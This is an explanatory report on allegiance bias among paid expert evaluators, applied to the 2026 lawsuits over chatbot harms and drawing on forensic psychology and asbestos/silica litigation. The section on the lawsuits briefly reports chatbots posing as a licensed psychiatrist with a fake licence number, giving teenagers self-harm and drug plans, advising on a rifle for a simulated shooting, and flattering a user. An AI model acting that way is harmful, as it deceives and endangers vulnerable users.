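# Allegiance bias in AI harm evaluators paid through litigation

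## Who pays for evidence of AI harm, and what is allegiance bias?

A person who sues the maker of a chatbot has to show that the product failed and that the failure caused an injury. A court can rarely settle either point by reading a conversation, so a person or organisation, called an AI harm evaluator, has to test the product or go through the logs and report what went wrong. The evaluator's evidence is the failure record, which consists of the prompts and outputs, the settings and model version, the grades, and the rule used for grading. In a lawsuit, one side, called the retaining party, usually hires and pays the evaluator. Researchers have long asked whether expert witnesses' findings come to favour the side that retains them, a tendency called allegiance bias or, in forensic psychology, adversarial allegiance.

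### The lawsuits in late 2026

An early, closely watched suit concerned Character.AI, an app on which users talk with artificial characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the main claims go forward and accepted that the app could count as a product under product liability law (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

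Most of the private suits now target OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, and two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers filed seven more cases that November. At the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination puts related suits before a single judge for pretrial work. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations suing, says in its *Case Update* that the shared question is whether OpenAI's GPT-4o model was a defective product. That August a second judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability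 cases* (2026). Such a team ordinarily chooses the experts whose reports serve all the plaintiffs, so a few evaluators could supply the technical evidence for most of the families.

States have also sued, starting with Kentucky, which brought the first state chatbot harm case, against Character.AI, in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI, accusing the company of hurting children and misleading the public about safety. They filed in eight state courts but share the same counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. OpenAI answered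 that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). An unofficial tally in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) put the number of injury and state suits against OpenAI at about 80 by mid-October.

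No jury appears to have returned a verdict in any of these chatbot cases yet. The families' suits were still before the San Francisco court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026. The nearest verdicts concern social media. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) describes two from March 2026. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google over addictive design, and Meta lost a New Mexico case that carried a $375 million penalty.

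### Who may pay an evaluator, and for what

Before filing a suit, a plaintiffs' law firm may pay for a test of the chatbot, or for a reading of the client's conversations, to learn whether it has a case. Later it may pay for a written expert report and for testimony. It may also hire a consulting expert, who advises the lawyers but does not testify. The other side can rarely obtain a consulting expert's findings, so a test that turns out badly for the client can stay in the firm's files. Firms have a strong incentive to look for cases. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, notes that many are building practices around AI suicide suits and advertising for clients.

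Developers buy the same services for their defence, and they also pay for tests before they release a product. A state attorney general can assign an investigator on the public payroll or hire an outside expert. Regulators can commission tests or ask companies about their own. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how companies evaluate companion chatbots.

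Foundations and donors are less directly involved in litigation. They fund university researchers and advocacy groups, who publish tests that any side may cite without paying for them. But some advocacy groups are litigants themselves. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, for example, are among the plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and the defendants include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If such a group ran its own tests, it would be both evaluator and litigant.

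### Evaluators whose work has entered a lawsuit

Pennsylvania, which sued Character.AI in May 2026, paid the salary of the investigator who tested the service. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the investigator, who worked for the state's licensing department, opened a free account with a government email address and searched for "psychiatry". According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, a chatbot then claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. However, anyone can check a licence number, so this finding depends little on a grader's judgment.

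Payment is harder to trace in the private suits. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the design of technology, was an expert consultant to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Garcia case. According to its *Litigation Case Study* on that suit, it researched Character.AI's design, trained the legal team in how the product works, and concluded that Sewell Setzer's experience was not an isolated event. Its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI describes a similar role at the launch of the Raine case. In both cases, the group also worked on press coverage and argued for regulation. Neither case study mentions a fee, so it is unknown whether the lawyers paid the group. An organisation that publicises a suit against a product and campaigns for a law would have reasons to find fault with that product even if it were unpaid.

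Florida took another route and filled its complaint with tests that outsiders had already published.

| Tester | What the tester did | What Florida reported |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group | Posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT | A cursory warning, then detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury |
| Andrew Clark, psychiatrist at Boston University | Put the ideas of simulated troubled teenagers to several chatbots, ChatGPT among them | Support for a depressed girl's month alone in her bedroom in 90% of trials, and for dropping out of school in 40% |
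| Nina Vasan, psychiatrist at Stanford | Led a study in which a researcher posed as a girl who was hearing voices | Enthusiasm for the girl's plan to go off into the woods |
| Mark Follman, *Mother Jones* magazine | Simulated the planning of a mass shooting | Advice on the choice of a rifle |
| Steven Adler, former OpenAI safety researcher | Examined the chat logs of a user, Allan Brooks | Agreement with Brooks in 86% of communications, flattery in 91% |

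The Florida Attorney General named no payer for any of these tests. The state may have paid for none of them, but it chose which ones to cite, and a plaintiff has no reason to cite a test that the product passed. That choice matters when reading the complaint's claim that "Every investigation into adolescent use of ChatGPT leads to the same result". Clark's percentages also pool several chatbots, although Florida used them against one company. Brooks, Adler's subject, has a stake as a plaintiff in one of the cases listed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

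Evaluators on the developers' side are less visible because defendants don't file the complaint, where evaluators' work can be presented, and usually name their experts only later in a case.

### Bias, fraud, disagreement and error

Two accounts of the same conversations can differ widely without anyone lying. In the Center for Humane Technology's account of the Raine case, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam Raine did. In its answer to the suit, which Calvert quotes, OpenAI says the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or to people he trusted. Both counts may be correct, but each side chose what to count.

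Allegiance bias is the tendency of an expert's findings to favour whoever is paying. It does not require dishonesty, since the expert may believe everything in the report. An expert who invents a result or reports a conclusion they know is false, by contrast, commits fraud.

Experts can also disagree honestly, for instance because the evidence is thin. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed in Frances and colleagues, expects experts in the chatbot suits to find symptoms and diagnoses fairly straightforward but causation harder, because there is little robust research on how chatbot use affects the mind. A company can argue that heavy use was a symptom of an illness that arose on its own, and opposing experts will probably dispute this case by case. If they differ only in how they read the science, each would give the same opinion if the other side had hired them.

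A tired grader misreads some replies as harmful and others as harmless, so these random errors tend to cancel out over many cases. Allegiance bias does not cancel out within a side, because it pushes that side's experts in the same direction. Plaintiffs' experts would still find more harm than defence experts, however many cases a researcher added to the sample.

### Selection and drift

Selection is one of two ways that experts' findings can come to differ according to who pays them. Lawyers hire experts who already lean their way, or experts choose the side they agree with. Suppose ten psychologists each read the same 100 chatbot replies and count those that encourage self-harm, and their counts range from 20 to 40. If the family's lawyer hires the psychologist who counted 40 and the company's lawyer hires the one who counted 20, the experts in court will differ by 20 replies even though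 neither has changed a grade.

Now suppose the two experts spend months working with the lawyers and then grade the replies again. The family's expert counts 45 and the company's counts 18. The gap has grown from 20 to 27, and if the change comes from being hired, the extra 7 is drift. A jury sees only the 27 and cannot tell how much of it came from drift and how much from the lawyers' choice of experts. Researchers can separate the two by assigning experts to sides at random, which removes the lawyers' choice. Hiding the payer's identity from a grader may prevent drift, but it doesn't stop a lawyer from picking a grader known to be severe.

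### Two ways to measure the gap

Effect size, written *d*, expresses how far apart two groups are. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread of scores:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If plaintiffs' experts rate a chatbot's harmfulness at 60 out of 100 on average, defence experts rate it at 50, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20, then *d* is the 10-point difference divided by 20, or 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the plaintiffs' experts would give a higher rating than the average defence expert. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although a small shift can still decide a case if it moves a finding past a legal threshold.

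Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent raters match on the same material. For yes-or-no grades, researchers often use kappa, which corrects for the matches expected by chance. If two raters grade 100 replies and each marks half of them harmful, chance would give about 50 matches. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible, or (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect. For numerical scores, researchers usually use an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items graded.

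High agreement does not rule out bias. Two graders hired by the same firm may agree because they share a bias. Some versions of the intraclass correlation also ignore constant differences, so an expert who always scores ten points above a colleague can appear to agree with that colleague perfectly. Low agreement may simply reflect a vague grading rule, though a vague rule also makes it easier for graders to favor whoever is paying them.

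### From complaint to trial

Suppose an evaluator opens an account as a 14-year-old, sends 100 prompts and grades 30 of the replies dangerous. The family's lawyers put the figure into the complaint as an allegation. If the company asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the allegation is true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case went no further than that. In discovery, when the sides exchange evidence, the evaluator or another expert writes a report explaining the method and conclusion. The company's expert replies, and lawyers question both experts under oath. The company can then ask the judge to keep the finding from the jury. Federal judges apply the Daubert standard to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, while state courts follow their own rules. If the finding is not excluded, the evaluator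 presents it at trial, the company's lawyers cross-examine, and the jury decides how much the 30 replies matter. A settlement can end the case at any point before that, as it did for Character.AI, and the untested figure in the complaint may then be the only one the public sees.

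## Do opposing experts in real cases reach different findings on the same evidence?

The chatbot suits do not appear to have produced a published set of opposing expert reports yet, so the evidence on how much opposing experts disagree comes from older litigation. Measuring the gap requires opposing experts who graded the same person or item on the same scale. Such cases are rare because experts in most lawsuits write free-form opinions, which can't be compared numerically. But in American trials over whether to commit sexual offenders after prison, psychologists for both sides often fill in the same checklist. And in lawsuits over asbestos and silica dust, doctors graded chest X-rays that other doctors could grade again.

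### The Texas commitment trials

Texas can place a sexual offender under civil commitment, which is compulsory treatment and supervision that begins when his prison sentence ends, if a court finds him likely to offend again. State law requires an evaluator to measure psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness, deceit and impulsiveness. Almost every evaluator uses the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. The evaluator interviews the man, reads his file and scores 20 traits as 0 (absent), 1 (present in some respects) or 2 (clearly present). A total of 30 out of 40 is the usual cut-off for calling someone a psychopath. Some items, such as juvenile delinquency, come largely from the file, while others, such as superficial charm or lack of remorse, depend on the impression the man makes.

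In 2008 the psychologists Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues published a review of all 43 commitment trials that Texas had held since passing its law in 2000. In 23 of them, the state's expert and the defence expert had each reported a total score for the same man after access to essentially the same file. The state's experts gave an average score of 25.9 and the defence experts 18.0, a gap of 7.8 points and an effect size of 1.03, which is large by the usual convention. The state's expert gave the higher score in 17 cases and the defence expert in four, and the scores matched in two. Random error alone would produce a split as lopsided as 17 to 4 less than 1% of the time.

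Some disagreement is normal, since the checklist has a standard error of up to 3 points. The researchers therefore expected two experts to differ by more than 6 points in fewer than 5% of cases, but 14 of the 23 pairs did. Their threshold was a little strict, because both scores in a pair contain error. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so chance alone would produce differences of more than 6 points in about 16% of pairs, or roughly four of the 23, which is still far fewer than the 14 observed.

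The intraclass correlation between the two sides' scores in Texas was .39. Hare's manual gives .86 for male prisoners in research studies, and *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised* (Ismail and Looman, 2018) describes the Texas figure as significantly lower. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 23 pairs, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, .72, is below .86.

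The state's experts scored nine men at or above the psychopathy cut-off of 30, while the defence experts scored only one that high. The two sides disagreed about eight men, and each time the state's expert put the man at or above the cut-off and the defence expert put him below. They agreed that one man reached it and 14 did not. Chance alone would have produced about 14 agreements, so these 15 give a kappa of only .13.

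Several features of these trials could widen the gap without any allegiance bias. State agencies commissioned the first evaluation to screen prisoners, and the state's lawyers then chose about 15 men a year to pursue, presumably favouring high scorers. Some high scores are partly due to luck, so even a neutral second evaluator would tend to score these men lower. If neutral evaluators agree at .86, a man who first scored 10 points above average would lose 1.4 points on average the second time. If they agree at .60, the figure that Rutherford and colleagues reported in 1999 for scores taken two years apart, he would lose 4. The choice of cases could explain part of the 7.8 points, though probably not all of them.

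Defence experts, unlike the state's, were also free to leave out a checklist score. In 19 of the trials only the state's expert reported one, and the defence experts gave no reason in their depositions for the omission. If some of them left out scores that would have hurt the client, the 23 remaining pairs make the two sides' scoring look more different than it is. Omitting an unwelcome score would itself favour the retaining party, but in a different way from scoring low.

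The sample of experts was also small. Eleven psychologists produced all 46 scores, and one of them supplied 12 of the 23 defence scores, so about half of the defence average reflects how one person filled in the checklist.

### Disagreement without opposing sides

In a follow-up on more Texas cases, Meeks, Turner and colleagues, including Murrie and Boccaccini, compared opposing experts' scores on three instruments (*Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings*, 2009). The differences often favoured the side that had retained each expert. On the psychopathy checklist, the effect size was above .83, according to Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues (*Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct*, 2012). The other two instruments, the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool and the Static-99, predict reoffending. The Static-99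 is a short scale that evaluators score mostly from a man's age and criminal record.

For comparison, Miller, Otto and colleagues measured agreement on the same three instruments in Florida, where a state agency hired all the evaluators and none worked for the defence (*Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*).

| Instrument | Evaluators for one Florida agency (Miller and colleagues) | Opposing experts in Texas (Meeks and colleagues) |
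|---|---|---|
| Static-99 | .78 | .64 |
| Minnesota screening tool | .74 | .48 |
| Psychopathy checklist | .60 | .42 |

The opposing experts in Texas agreed less than the Florida evaluators on every instrument. But even the Florida evaluators, who weren't working for opposing sides, agreed much less on the psychopathy checklist than evaluators in research studies do. Much of the disagreement in Texas may therefore come from ordinary practice, in which evaluators have different training and interview the same man on different days. The comparison is rough because the two states used different evaluators and assessed different men.

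The Static-99 performed best in both places, and Meeks and colleagues judged that allegiance influenced it less. Two experts who count a man's convictions from the same file have little room to differ. Allegiance probably also influences some of an AI harm evaluator's findings more than others. The fake licence number in the Pennsylvania case against Character.AI is a checkable fact, like a conviction, but a grade such as "encourages self-harm" requires more judgment, as a rating of "lack of remorse" does.

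Evidence from Canada shows that clinicians in the field can agree very well. Ismail and Looman compared two sets of checklist scores for 178 sexual offenders in federal prisons. Staff at an intake unit scored each man, and staff at a treatment centre scored him again an average of about three years later. No lawyer had hired either group. The averages were 24.3 and 23.6, and agreement was .90. Harris, Rice and Cormier (2013), in *Research and Clinical Scoring of the Psychopathy Checklist Can Show Good Agreement*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing trained clinicians' scores for 58 offenders with an experienced researcher's. So an agreement of .39 is not an inevitable result of using the checklist or of the delay between interviews.

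A narrow range of scores does not explain the low agreement between the Texas experts. An intraclass correlation shrinks when the people in a sample resemble one another, which is why agreement in the prison study dropped to .63 among men who had scored 25 or more at intake. The same effect could lower agreement in Texas if only high scorers went to trial. But the Texas scores varied about as much as the Canadian prison scores, with standard deviations of 8.5 for the state's experts and 6.6 for the defence's, against 7.3 and 7.5 in the prisons. A narrow range would also not explain why the defence score was usually the lower one.

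Canadian cases with retained experts are harder to interpret. Edens and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Ismail and Looman, examined a large sample of Canadian cases that included non-sexual offences and found poor agreement throughout, even between experts on the same side. The case for allegiance bias in Texas therefore depends on the direction of the differences, not on low agreement alone.

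### One score, two reports

Experts can also agree on a score and still give a court different impressions of it. A score on the Static-99R, the revised Static-99, means little to a judge until an expert converts it into a rate of reoffending, which requires choosing a comparison group. If men with a certain score reoffended at a rate of 10% in a sample of ordinary offenders and 20% in a sample of men whom officials had already identified as high-risk, an expert could correctly report either rate for that score.

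*Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 experts about how they make such choices and found little consensus. Experts who usually worked for the defence leaned towards practices that suggest lower risk, while those who usually worked for the prosecution leaned towards practices that suggest higher risk. The two sides' counts in the Raine case differed for a similar reason.

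The survey relies on experts' own accounts of what they do, which may be too generous, and most of the experts had already chosen sides when they were surveyed. *Psychopathy Checklist-Revised Use and Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Evaluations*, a survey of 95 evaluators, found signs of allegiance in how they interpreted checklist scores. It also found a "bias blind spot", in that evaluators tended to accept more readily that bias might affect other evaluators' scoring than their own. An expert's sincere assurance of neutrality is therefore weak evidence.

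### X-rays in asbestos suits

Reading X-rays for asbestos suits resembles an AI harm evaluator's work more than scoring a prisoner does, because the expert looks for harm in a large batch of records a law firm has gathered. In the United States, doctors who do this work can qualify as B readers by passing an examination set by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute. About half the candidates pass. B readers grade films on a 12-step international scale from normal to advanced disease. A grade of 1/0 means the reader considered calling the film normal but settled on slight disease, and it is enough to support a compensation claim.

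Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins (2004) collected 551 films that plaintiffs' readers had called positive and asked six outside specialists, also B readers, to regrade them. The results cover 492 readings by the plaintiffs' readers and 2,952 by the outsiders, six per film. The plaintiffs' readers had marked 95.9% of the films positive for changes in the lung tissue. The outsiders did so in 4.5% of their readings, as Pal (2004) reported in *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*. The groups also disagreed about the quality of the films. The plaintiffs' readers rated 66.5% of them good and none unreadable, while the outsiders rated 33.4% good and 5% unreadable. In an editorial published with the study, the radiologists Murray Janower and Leonard Berlin noted that earlier research had found readers of chest X-rays differing by about 30%, and never by this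 much.

Both percentages depend on how the films were selected. Lawyers obtained the X-rays, had doctors of their choice read them, and used the ones that supported a claim. A film got into the sample because someone had called it positive, so 95.9% is not the rate at which plaintiffs' readers found disease among the workers they examined.

Picking films in this way can create a large gap even between the findings of honest readers. Suppose a careful doctor reads the films of 1,000 healthy workers and wrongly marks 10% of them positive. The law firm keeps only those 100 films. If equally careful doctors reread them and make independent mistakes at the same rate, they will each mark about 10 positive. The first reader appears to have found disease in 100% of the films and the others in about 10%, though all of them read equally well.

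Dave Chervenick, a lawyer at a plaintiffs' firm in Pittsburgh, replied to the study by saying that his firm's readers generally find asbestos damage in only about 15% of cases, according to Pal (2004), in *Part I: The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers*. His figure is compatible with 95.9%, since the 15% would refer to everyone the firm's doctors examined and the 95.9% to films that had already passed that screening. But it does not remove the gap between the plaintiffs' readers and the outsiders. If both groups applied the same standard, a film that one reader had called positive should be at least as likely as an average film to be called positive by the next. The outsiders should then have marked at least 15% of the selected films positive, and they marked 4.5%. So if Chervenick's figure held for the plaintiffs' readers in the study, which nobody has shown, they applied a looser standard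 than the outsiders.

The readings of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, may give a fairer comparison because the lawyers seem to have picked most of the films for changes in the lung tissue. Plaintiffs' readers reported pleural abnormalities in 26.4% of films, and the outside readers reported them in 7.6%. That gap is still wide, but much smaller than the one between 95.9% and 4.5%.

David Setter, a Denver lawyer who defended asbestos companies, helped to start the study after noticing that plaintiffs' lawyers kept returning to the same B readers. In 2001 he and Otha Linton, who had helped to create the B reader programme, took the question to Johns Hopkins. Linton became a co-author, and he and his colleagues were also campaigning for a bill to penalise fraudulent asbestos claims. The study tested only the plaintiffs' readers. The six outsiders received no equivalent batch of films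 from defence files, so the study could not show whether defence readers overlook disease. Another defence lawyer, H. Lane Young, told Pal that his side's readers usually match the original hospital report, but he had an obvious interest in the answer.

Afzal Ahmed, a B reader at a hospital in West Virginia, also objected that the six outsiders varied widely among themselves on matters such as film quality. He would have liked them to reread films from their own earlier work to see whether they over-read as well. Attfield and Petsonk, both scientists at NIOSH, noted in *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis* (2004) that letters to the journal had criticised the study's design and conclusions. They added that there is no gold standard for grading these films in any setting, and that improper procedures can favour either side. Some workers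 with serious lung disease have films that look normal, so the 4.5% cannot be taken as the true rate of illness among the claimants.

Even with these limitations, the study is good evidence that most of the films chosen by plaintiffs' lawyers would not have persuaded a doctor those lawyers had not chosen. It does not reliably estimate how biased any individual reader was. Berlin described one way such a gap could arise. If a lawyer finds a reader who tends to over-read, "either out of ignorance or a more nefarious motive", word spreads and that reader gets more calls, while careful readers get less work.

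### The silica diagnoses

A year later, a court discredited the way paid readers had produced diagnoses. More than 10,000 people, most of them suing in Mississippi, claimed that silica dust had given them silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. In *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation* (2005), the federal judge Janis Jack questioned the doctors and the companies that had hired them over three days of hearings. She noted that Mississippi plaintiffs had filed about 76 silicosis claims in 2001 and about 10,642 in 2002, yet no health agency had noticed an outbreak. The more than 9,000 plaintiffs who filled in fact sheets named some 8,000 doctors, but only 12 had diagnosed the silicosis, and hardly any of the 12 had ever treated the plaintiffs they diagnosed.

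The fact sheets listed George Martindale, a radiologist in Alabama, as the diagnosing doctor for 3,617 plaintiffs. He had produced those reports on 48 days, an average of 75 a day, often in the evening after his normal job. N&M, a screening company, paid him $35 for each. He testified that he had diagnosed nobody and did not know the criteria for diagnosing silicosis. He had believed he was giving a second opinion on X-rays another doctor had already examined, and he had let the company add a sentence of diagnosis to his reports.

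N&M had a stronger reason than Martindale to want positive results. It took X-rays from a van in car parks, and the law firm Campbell Cherry paid it $750 for each person who received a diagnosis and signed up as a client, and nothing for anyone else. Jack estimated that N&M earned about $3.2 million from that firm. A second firm, O'Quinn, Laminack & Pirtle, paid $335 for each positive diagnosis. Heath Mason, one of N&M's owners, testified that as a business "you had to do large numbers".

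N&M could also seek more readings of a film until it got the one it needed. When a law firm wanted a second doctor to confirm a positive film and that doctor disagreed, N&M sent the film to a third, and Mason thought some films might have gone to a fourth. Repeated readings can produce many false positives even if none of the doctors is biased. If three doctors each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly reading a healthy film as positive, the chance that at least one will do so is 49% (1 − 0.8³).

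The most telling evidence came from doctors who had read the same people's X-rays for two different lawsuits. Asbestos tends to leave irregular, linear scars low in the lungs, while silica tends to leave small, round ones higher up. Ray Harron, the most prolific of the 12 doctors, had earlier read X-rays of 1,807 of the silica plaintiffs for asbestos claims. He reported only irregular scars in 99% of those readings. When the law firms turned to silica, he found round scars in practically all of the same people. The scars are permanent, so the irregular ones should not have disappeared. Harron attributed the changes to normal variation in one doctor's readings, but two other physicians, one of whom had diagnosed a plaintiff in the case, testified that such variation could not explain so many reversals. Jack concluded that Harron was finding whichever disease he was "currently being paid to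 find".

Another reader, James Ballard, had graded one woman's X-ray twice, apparently from the same film. He reported irregular marks and extensive thickening of the pleura for the asbestos suit, but round marks and no thickening for the silica suit. He suggested that someone might have mixed up the films, but the defendants produced twelve more such reversals. Ballard also explained how a reversal might happen without deliberate fraud. The testing company or the law firm told him which dust a person had inhaled, and he took that as a request to look for the matching disease. He said that faint round marks are hard to see and that a reader who expects them looks more closely. He accepted that this could sway a reading.

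The grades were also too uniform. Ballard gave 80% of his positive films a 1/0, the lowest grade that supports a claim, and another 19% the next grade up. More than 92% of the 6,510 readings by all the doctors fell into those two grades. John Parker, who had once run the B reader programme, testified that a real group of sick workers would show a spread from slight to severe disease.

On blinding, Jack relied on the guidelines for the international grading scale, under which readers in research studies should consider only the X-ray, because other details about the person can bias the result. Harron recited this rule in his testimony, but Jack wrote that in practice the doctors knew exactly which disease they were supposed to find and "did as they were told". She also adopted Parker's description of a proper mass screening, in which the organisers mix in films that several earlier readers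 have judged normal or abnormal, so they can detect a reader who marks normal films positive. None of the challenged doctors had worked under such a check, and Jack thought this was obviously because it would have reduced the number of positive diagnoses. As support, she cited the Johns Hopkins study, whose outside readers she described as a blinded panel, and a set of 65 asbestos cases reviewed by experts whom another judge, Carl Rubin, had appointed. Rubin's experts found no sign of asbestos disease on the X-rays in 42 cases, but they did find some sign in the rest, about a third. That is far more than the 4.5% in the Johns Hopkins study, which is another reason not to apply that figure to asbestos claimants in general.

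Courts had seen similar screening before 2005, but not in such detail. In 1990 a federal court in Kansas refused to dismiss a manufacturer's fraud claims over an asbestos screening programme, according to Schachtman Law's *Legal Remedies for Suspect Medical Science in Products Cases*. Jack found that she lacked jurisdiction over most of the 2005 suits and could exclude testimony in only one, which had 100 plaintiffs. She wrote up her findings on the rest so that state judges would not have to repeat the hearings. By early 2006, more than half of the claims returned to those judges had been dismissed.

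The silica diagnoses are a poor guide to how a typical expert behaves. Martindale put his name to a statement he knew was false, which is closer to fraud than to allegiance bias by the definitions used here. Payment by the plaintiffs' side also did not corrupt everyone. Jay Segarra, who had diagnosed one plaintiff in the litigation and had worked on other lawsuits, spent 60 to 90 minutes on each person and used the same method for lawyers as for his own patients. The litigation does show how payment per positive finding can affect every stage of the work, including the choice of doctors, the questions on the forms and the number of times a film is read. Each doctor can meanwhile assume that someone else has made the careful diagnosis.

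### Selection and drift in the court records

The Texas transcripts cannot show how much of the 7.8-point gap came from selection and how much from drift, but evaluators' scores varied enough for selection to have had a large effect. *Do Some Evaluators Report Consistently Higher or Lower PCL-R Scores Than Others* (Boccaccini, Turner and Murrie, 2008) examined scores for 321 Texas offenders from 20 evaluators, all under contract to the state and none hired by the defence. Differences between evaluators accounted for more than 30% of the variation in scores, and the averages of two of the busiest evaluators differed by almost 10 points. Those two saw different men, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a defence lawyer who knew the local evaluators could have produced the whole gap by hiring a habitually low scorer, without any drift.

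*Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training*, from CONCEPT at Palo Alto University, describes later data from the same state on 14 evaluators who had assessed 558 offenders. Their scores also differed widely, even after researchers allowed for the men's self-reported antisocial traits. The differences were smaller among the 11 evaluators who had attended a training workshop. Texas defence lawyers often asked more than one psychologist for a preliminary opinion before choosing one to retain, and the opinions they turned down do not appear in the trial record.

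Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct*, tried to separate the sources of disagreement by having two independent raters rescore the files of 44 men on whom opposing experts had differed. Ismail and Looman report that the study attributed 28% of the variability in scores to allegiance and 34% to the scoring habits of individual experts. But "allegiance" here means only that scores varied with the side that hired the expert. The 28% therefore doesn't distinguish experts who get defence work because they have always scored low from experts whose scores fell after the defence hired them.

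Harron's reversals come closer to isolating drift because he was the reader both times, so a lawyer's choice between readers cannot explain them. But he worked for plaintiffs in both sets of lawsuits, so his case cannot show how working for defendants would have affected his readings. The differences between the two sets were the diagnosis the plaintiffs needed and what the screening company told him about each person. The records also don't show whether he saw what he expected to see or wrote down what he knew would sell.

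Court files also lack most of the evidence that would help answer the question, including most of the films that a screening company's doctors called normal, the reports of consulting experts, and the cases that settled before anyone testified. More trials would measure the gap between opposing experts more precisely, but they would not show how much of it comes from selection and how much from drift. Murrie and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 2013 to separate the two.

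## Does being hired change an expert's judgment, or do lawyers choose experts who already agree?

Being hired changes some experts' judgments. In a randomised experiment, experts who had spent 15 minutes with a lawyer gave scores that differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations, depending on which side they thought he represented. But a lawyer who consults several experts and hires the most favourable one can create a larger gap without changing anyone's mind. The size of that gap in real cases is unknown.

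### The 2013 experiment

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) describes an experiment on experts whom no lawyer had chosen. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini, Lucy Guarnera and Katrina Rufino paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and deceived them about who the client was. To recruit them, they offered free training in the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised and the Static-99R in return for a day of paid scoring. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the two-day course, and all but ten returned three weeks later to score files at $100 each.

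On that day each participant spent about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer who had become a professor. He told a random half of them that he worked for the defence and the rest that he worked for the prosecution. Karen Franklin, a forensic psychologist, describes his script in *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). He said as a defender that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending, and as a prosecutor that the men his unit brought to trial were more likely to reoffend than other sex offenders. In both roles he hinted at more work if the day went well.

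The files came from real cases and held arrest documents, victims' statements, prison disciplinary records and earlier psychological evaluations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Three of the offenders had child victims and one had adult victims. The participants could not interview the men, so the researchers wrote an interview transcript for each file from the man's records. One file, given to some of the participants, described a man very low in psychopathy. The researchers included it to see whether the effect would shrink when defence experts had little room to score lower.

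The researchers discarded the data from four participants who guessed the truth. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) puts the number of experts at 99, presumably after other exclusions.

| Instrument and files | Difference between the sides | Effect size (*d*) | Pairs in which the prosecution expert scored more than two standard errors higher |
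|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy checklist, three main files | Prosecution experts about 3 points higher on each | 0.55 to 0.85 | 29% |
| Psychopathy checklist, low-psychopathy file | No clear effect | Not significant | Not reported |
| Static-99R | Prosecution experts slightly higher | 0.14 to 0.42 | 18–20% |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.85 means that about 80% of the prosecution experts scored the man higher than the average defence expert did. At 0.14, the smallest effect on the Static-99R, the figure is about 56%. Franklin reports that the difference on the Static-99R was statistically significant for only one of the four files, while Short describes it as not significant at all.

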